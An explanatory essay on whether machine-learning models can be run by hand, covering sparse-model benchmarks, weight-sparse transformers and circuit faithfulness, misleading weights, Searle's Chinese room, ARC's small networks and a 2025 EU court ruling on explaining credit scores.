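Billa and colleagues ran a broader test, using datasets that weren't chosen to support a conclusion. They took 216 real datasets from a public collection, leaving out artificial ones and those with too many missing values. The task was to predict a number in 137 of them and to give a yes-or-no answer in the other 79. They tested nine methods on the number tasks and seven on the yes-or-no tasks, tuned each method separately for every dataset, and measured accuracy on examples the model hadn't seen. They limited ordinary trees to six levels because deeper ones could have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

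In two of their comparisons, Billa and colleagues changed the size of a model but kept its class the same. The lasso used fewer weights than ordinary linear regression, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Optimal sparse trees were much smaller than ordinary trees and only slightly less accurate. They took about 100 times longer to train, but that doesn't slow down someone running the finished tree by hand.

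The optimal trees were small partly because of the penalty per leaf, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.2. At 0.2, an optimal tree can't have more than three leaves. A tree with a single leaf can get at least half of the yes-or-no answers right, so its error rate plus penalty is at most 0.7, while a tree with four leaves has a penalty of 0.8 even if it makes no errors.

The choice of simple class mattered more when the task was to predict a number. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each feature, were the most accurate. The next group included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and linear models with added squares and products of features. Plain linear models, the lasso, trees and k-nearest neighbours were in the lowest group. On yes-or-no tasks, the results of most methods overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking, apart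 from a slight lead for boosting machines and poor results for one simple probability method.

The difference makes sense because a yes-or-no prediction hides many errors. If the true risk is 80%, a model that estimates 60% and one that estimates 79% both predict yes. When the task is to predict a number, every curve in the relationship that a straight line misses adds to the error.

Symbolic regression gives the clearest sign of a model being too small. It did very well on small datasets but did worse relative to other methods as the number of examples grew. Tripling its training time on ten of the larger datasets made almost no difference. Billa and colleagues attribute the decline to its strict penalty on formula length, because its formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones. A penalty that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in 200 examples may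 be too strict for 200,000.

A person may be able to step through the most accurate method in the benchmark, a boosting machine without combined effects, because it is an additive model. It stores far more numbers than a linear model but takes about as many steps.

However, the benchmark included no black boxes, so it can't show whether interpretable models predict as well as the best large ones. It shows that builders can often shrink a linear model or a tree with little loss of accuracy, but that limiting a model to linear relationships, or a tree to a few questions, can make it much less accurate when the task is to predict a number.

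### Images and text

Small models do badly on images because a single pixel means very little. Nobody can say why the brightness of the 300th pixel should affect a prediction, as a doctor can for blood pressure. Writing a 4 slightly further to the right changes many of its pixels but not which digit it is, so a rule with five conditions about particular pixels would fail. Rudin accepts that sparsity in pixels makes no sense, and that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision.

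Small models have a similar problem with text. A sparse linear model can catch a lot of spam by giving points to individual words, but it gives the same total to "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". To tell them apart, it needs features for combinations of words, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly.

One approach lets a large network find meaningful features and keeps only the last stage small. Rudin describes a network that recognises birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was built from. A person could do the final addition, but the similarities come from a deep network that nobody could run by hand.

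### A network that a small tree can imitate

In 2018, Wu and co-authors tried to bring the network itself closer to something a person could step through. During training, they repeatedly fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions and measured the average number of questions on a path through the tree. They penalized the network more when the paths were longer. Path length changes in jumps, which ordinary training methods can't handle, so they trained a second, small network to estimate it from the first network's weights.

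"Beyond Sparsity: Tree Regularization of Deep Models for Interpretability" tested tree regularization on artificial tasks and on medical data about sepsis and HIV. It reported that people could simulate the resulting networks more easily than networks with a penalty on their weights, without a loss of accuracy. But the person steps through a decision tree that approximates the network, and this tree is a separate model that can disagree with the network.

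### Language models with few connections

A more recent approach removes connections from the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

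The OpenAI researchers then looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that do a particular job. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text in code with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many nodes (the network's smallest working parts) as they could while keeping the error below a target. They removed a node by fixing it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with similar overall performance.

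The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows.

1. One unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark, and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.
4. A positive value leads to a double closing mark, and a negative value to a single one.

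A person could work through this circuit in minutes. A second circuit, which tracks whether one list in the code is inside another, has seven nodes and four connections in its simplified form. It averages a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret.

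Running the whole model by hand is still impractical. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, put the number of nonzero weights in a sparse transformer at tens of thousands. If each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, and each operation takes ten seconds, a model with 50,000 nonzero weights would take about 12 days per token. Skipping units whose value is zero could save perhaps three-quarters of that time. With ten million nonzero weights, the full calculation would take more than six years per token.

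The loss of capability is also large. Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed made it worse at predicting code. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and its circuits, presumably because there were more connections to choose from during training. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and use than dense models of similar ability. They expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

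The small circuits may also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule.

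In another of Drori's tests, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned it using only sentences about a man and a woman. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Their output was apparently just the opposite of the second person's gender. Someone running such a circuit by hand would get the right answer on the original task by a method the full model doesn't use. Drori blames the pruning, not sparse training, so a better way of finding circuits might fix this.

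Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual weights instead of circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. They then checked the rule on new text. By their strictest test, about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. Most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still lack a reliable short description.

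A network can also be made sparse by limiting its active units instead of its weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 units in the main part of each layer to be active for any token. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 units were enough to give "eat" at least 95% of the probability it had in the full model. The median across 15 other examples was 12 units.

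These counts leave out the parts of the network that move information between words and the work of finding the active units. To know which eight units are largest, a person has to calculate all 8,192, each from 256 numbers. Over five layers, this takes about 21 million steps, or nearly seven years for one token. The explanation is short because the person can ignore the inactive units after calculating them.

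### Eight billion parameters and 33,000 concepts

Some large language models count as interpretable for reasons unrelated to whether a person could run them by hand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Its designers built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and trained the model to pass its predictions through them, along with a part for information the names don't cover. The contributions of the concepts and this extra part add up exactly to the score for each possible word, so a person can see which concepts raised it.

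On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing. Madsen and colleagues found that adding concepts reduced performance by a small and roughly fixed amount as they trained larger models. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Their definition of interpretability also requires that people can understand and follow how a model combines its concepts, and they note that no human can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions.

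Neither result makes the network small. The concept part of Steerling-8B accounts for 4% of its parameters, and the rest of the network computes how strongly each concept applies. A person taking ten seconds per step would need about 5,000 years to work through the network's pass for one token.

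## What does a person still not know after running a model by hand?

Someone who correctly runs a model by hand learns what output it gives for that input. That is enough to expose a wrong birth date or faulty software. Lipton suggests that people can contest a decision only if its explanation makes falsifiable claims and they can get the decision changed when one proves false. A risk score worked out by hand meets the first condition and helps with the second, because a lawyer can check each line and redo the sum.

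But working through the calculation doesn't show whether the model's rules are right. After adding up the score, the lawyer still doesn't know whether being 21 should add two points, or any.

### Features that mean nothing to the reader

A feature such as the brightness of a single pixel can be meaningless to a reader even when nobody has replaced its name with a code. Owen Shen compared two decision trees for the MNIST digits, each with three levels of questions. The first used five features of an image that anyone can picture: its average brightness, the average brightness of its outline, the number of corners in the outline, its width and its height. This tree was right on 33% of the training images. The second used the brightness of individual pixels and was right on about 50%.

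Both trees take three comparisons, so they are equally easy to run. A person can also see some sense in the first tree's comparisons. It classifies a digit less than 7.5 pixels wide as a 1, which is usually the thinnest digit, and uses the number of corners to help separate 4s from 7s. The second tree compares the brightness of particular pixels with thresholds, and Shen could not tell why training had picked those pixels.

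Neither tree reads digits well. A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, so it can't predict all ten digits. The gap between the two also depends on Shen's choice of five features, and a different set that included, say, the number of closed loops might have done better. Still, the first tree needed ten levels to reach about 50% accuracy, so in this case using features that meant something to a person led to either lower accuracy or a longer path.

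Sometimes the parameters do have a meaning that running the model doesn't reveal. Shen also trained a linear model on the digits. Someone running it would multiply hundreds of pixel values by their weights and learn nothing from any one weight. But when Shen arranged the weights for the digit 0 in the same grid as the pixels and coloured them by sign, the positive ones formed a rough curve around a blank centre.

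### Weights that mislead

Even when the features have plain names, a correct calculation can give a false impression of the world. Invented numbers for Lipton's example of vaccination and flu show how a weight can change sign.

| Group | People | Caught flu | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, vaccinated | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Older, unvaccinated | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Younger, vaccinated | 20 | 1 | 5% |
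| Younger, unvaccinated | 80 | 8 | 10% |

At either age, the flu rate was five percentage points lower among vaccinated people. But overall, 25 of the 100 vaccinated people caught flu, compared with 15 of the 100 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated people were older. A linear model whose only feature is vaccination therefore starts at 15% and adds 10 points for vaccination. If the model also uses age, it starts at 10%, adds 25 points for older people and subtracts 5 for vaccination.

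Anyone can run either model in a few seconds. They can also work out that if a vaccinated person had skipped the vaccine, the first model would have predicted a risk of 15% instead of 25%. That is true of the model, but it would be terrible medical advice. People who run models by hand may easily mistake such a result for a fact about the patient.

Lipton also describes a case from real medical data, which Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015. Their model predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death, and it gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, but because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have given asthma patients less of the treatment that was lowering their risk.

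A doctor stepping through such a model might notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk and become suspicious, which is a good reason to want models that people can read. This safeguard is unreliable, because people in the apartment experiments who could see the weights were often worse at correcting the model's mistake. Even a suspicious doctor could not learn from the model why asthma lowers the prediction, because the reason is how the hospital treated its patients, which none of the parameters record.

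### Rules with no evident reason

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people confuse two complaints about machine-learned models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so many, so complex and so dependent on each other that nobody can practically inspect them. It is nonintuitive if people can see the rules but can't make sense of why they hold. Their example of a nonintuitive rule, quoted from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, is a marketer's simple rule that uses the fruit you eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to you.

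Selbst and Barocas treat simulation as the test for inscrutability, so a model that a person can run by hand is not inscrutable. They call this a "remarkably flat and functional definition of understanding", though any richer definition would have to include it. Running the model shows a person how it behaves, but not why it behaves that way or whether the behaviour is justified.

Selbst and Barocas discuss a real credit-scoring system that the law professor Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had stayed up to about a year and a half got 30, and those who had stayed up to about three and a half years got 27. Applicants had to stay seven and a half years to get 39 again. Selbst and Barocas present this as an example of complexity, because the points fall and then rise. An applicant can still look up their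 own points in a moment, but they can't learn from the table why someone who moved in last month should be a better risk than someone who has been there for three years. Perhaps new tenants had recently passed a landlord's checks, or the lender's records contained a chance pattern.

A person who runs a model by hand may still not know which facts to call the reason for its decision. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Taylor imagined a score that adds up points for eight facts, such as the applicant's occupation and whether they own their home. An applicant who falls one point short would have passed with a slightly better result on any of the eight, so any of them could equally be called the main reason. The Federal Reserve advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender therefore has to choose among the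 eight more or less arbitrarily, even though it knows exactly how the score was calculated.

One possible remedy is to allow only features with an obvious connection to the outcome. Selbst and Barocas point out that this gives up much of the value of machine learning, which lies partly in finding patterns that people would not have guessed. Intuition helps people recognize rules that are plainly sensible or plainly outrageous, but it helps little with rules that are merely strange. Selbst and Barocas recommend asking builders to document how they made the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A person checking a score by hand would need those documents as well as the parameters to judge whether the points are reasonable.

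### Running a model that is better than you

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* (Barnett, 2019) makes a different objection to simulatability. If a person can step through a model and reach the same decisions, the person can perform as well as the model, so Barnett concludes that a simulatable model can perform no better than a human.

Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses game moves by playing out many possible continuations and favouring the moves that tend to lead to wins. Researchers understand it well. But if a powerful version were simulatable, a person could beat it just by following its procedure, which Barnett considers absurd. The definition therefore excludes an algorithm that most people in the field would call interpretable.

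The conclusion about human level doesn't hold for short formulas. In a passage that Selbst and Barocas quote, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that in several studies people predicted worse than a formula, even when they had seen its score. They overruled it because they knew more about the case, and they were wrong more often than not. Such formulas are often short enough to work out on paper, and a person who did that and accepted the answer would predict better than by using their own judgement.

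The objection confuses carrying out a procedure with being able to come up with it. The game of Nim shows the difference. Two players take turns removing any number of stones from any one heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. In 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published a rule for perfect play, which is applied below to heaps of 3, 4 and 5.

1. Write each heap as a sum of different numbers from the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on: 3 = 2 + 1, 4 = 4 and 5 = 4 + 1.
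2. Count how often each number appears. There are two 1s and two 4s, but only one 2.
3. Make a move that leaves every number appearing an even number of times. Taking two stones from the heap of 3 removes the unpaired 2.

Someone who learned this rule five minutes ago will beat a clever opponent who has never seen it, if they start from a position where such a move exists. They probably couldn't have invented the rule, and they may not know why it works. A comment under Barnett's post similarly suggests that training might produce a radically simple model that is both superhuman and easy to step through.

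Barnett is still right that nobody could do tree search by hand during a game, since a strong program may play out thousands of continuations before each move. But the obstacle is the number of steps, and a small model that beat every human expert would be no harder to run by hand than any other model of its size.

Barnett's alternative is theory simulatability. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours, then has to run it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, with no time limit but without looking at the parameters again. Tree search passes, because someone who knows the method and the rules of the game can eventually work through an example. A neural network fails unless it is small enough to memorise, because the person cannot calculate its output without the weights.

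This nearly reverses the ordinary definition, because it depends on rule length and stored size rather than the number of steps. A commenter on the post objects that large decision trees would fail, and Barnett agrees that they are much less interpretable than small ones. K-nearest neighbours would also fail on any realistic dataset, despite its one-sentence rule, because nobody can memorise 60,000 digits. Another commenter argues that deep networks ought to pass, since a person with the training data could learn the training procedure and rebuild the network. Barnett replies that this would show only that people understand the training.

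Unlike following a worksheet, working from a blank sheet of paper tests whether a person has grasped the method, but someone can pass by memorising. A lawyer could learn the risk assessment's point tables in an afternoon, score clients from memory, and still not know why a pending charge is worth three points.

### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a person can execute a program without understanding what it is about. Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the characters only by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and the rulebook specifies which characters to pass back. Unknown to him, the incoming characters are questions about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has carried out every step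 of the program and still understands no Chinese.

Searle was arguing against the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. The most common reply is that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stored characters, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if the person does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in their head. The person would then contain the entire system and still not understand any Chinese. Defenders of the reply can insist that the person's head would then hold two sets of beliefs, one in English and one in Chinese.

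Both sides of that dispute accept that the person following the rules doesn't understand Chinese, and this is the only part of the argument that matters for simulatability. Searle's answer also suggests that holding the whole model in mind, which is Lipton's stronger demand, would not guarantee understanding either.

### A network with 432 parameters

Searle's rulebook would be impossibly long, but research from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, suggests that the gap appears in small programs too. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of very small neural networks that are still hard to explain. One family reads a list of numbers, one at a time, and has to give the position of the second-largest.

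The simplest case has two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's researchers built a network for this case by hand, with two hidden units, A and B, and weights that are all 1 or −1. This is how it runs on the numbers 3 and 5.

1. A takes the first number, 3. B takes its negative, −3, which becomes 0.
2. The new value of A is the second number minus the old A plus the old B: 5 − 3 + 0 = 2. The new value of B is the old A minus the old B minus the second number: 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0.
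3. The score for the first position is A − B = 2, and the score for the second is B − A = −2. The first is higher, so the network picks the 3.

Someone who has done this knows that the network is right about 3 and 5, but they need a short argument to know that it is right about every pair of different numbers. After the first step, A − B equals the first number, because A keeps the number if it is positive and B keeps its size if it is negative. In the second step, A therefore becomes the second number minus the first, and B becomes the first minus the second, with whichever is negative replaced by zero. The first position therefore wins exactly when the first number is smaller.

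ARC's researchers looked for arguments like this in networks trained on the task. The step counts below follow from their equations, and the times again assume ten seconds a step.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Steps | Time by hand | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 23 | 4 minutes | Over 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 111 | 19 minutes | 98.5% | More or less |
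| 10 | 432 | 5,247 | 15 hours | 95.3% | No |

An auditor could run the largest of these networks by hand in two days. ARC's researchers, who know every parameter and can run the network as often as they like, could not fully explain why it is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to describe this simply.

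To count as understanding a network by ARC's standard, a researcher has to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, and the explanation can't contain more unexplained coincidences than training could have put there. Many people would accept a much weaker standard. But the number of steps needed to run a model clearly doesn't determine how hard it is to explain. The network with 432 parameters takes about as long to run as a linear model with 2,600 features, whose output is easy to explain because it is a weighted sum.

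### What counts as an explanation in European law

A court has considered whether the steps of a calculation are enough of an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit inadequate. European data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told the customer little more than that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight. It also supplied a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

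A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what information the company had to give the customer. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to each fact, and the exact ranges within which different facts got the same value. This is almost everything a person would need to run the model. The expert also wanted the company to disclose other scores from the same formula, so that the customer could check that it was the formula the company really used.

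The Vienna court asked the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether the law required this much. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that a company can't meet its duty by merely handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by giving a "detailed description of all the steps", because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The point about describing the steps matters most for simulatability, but the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions only the algorithm.

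The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. They added that the company must explain its calculation even if it is complicated.

The judges wrote about a *complex* formula, so their ruling doesn't imply that a short table of points would be inadequate. A table with five rows might be both the whole model and a concise explanation of it. A thousand-term linear model would not be a concise explanation, even though a patient person could run it in under six hours.

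An explanation that satisfies the Court may also leave the customer unable to check it. Someone who is told that a longer stay at the same address would have changed the result has learned something useful but must trust that the company's formula works that way. The Court dealt with part of this problem separately. Customers have a right to see their data and check that it is correct, and the company has to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it sent them.

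If a company says its formula is a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases. A judge or a court's expert may therefore be able to run the formula on the customer's data, even if the customer receives only the explanation.
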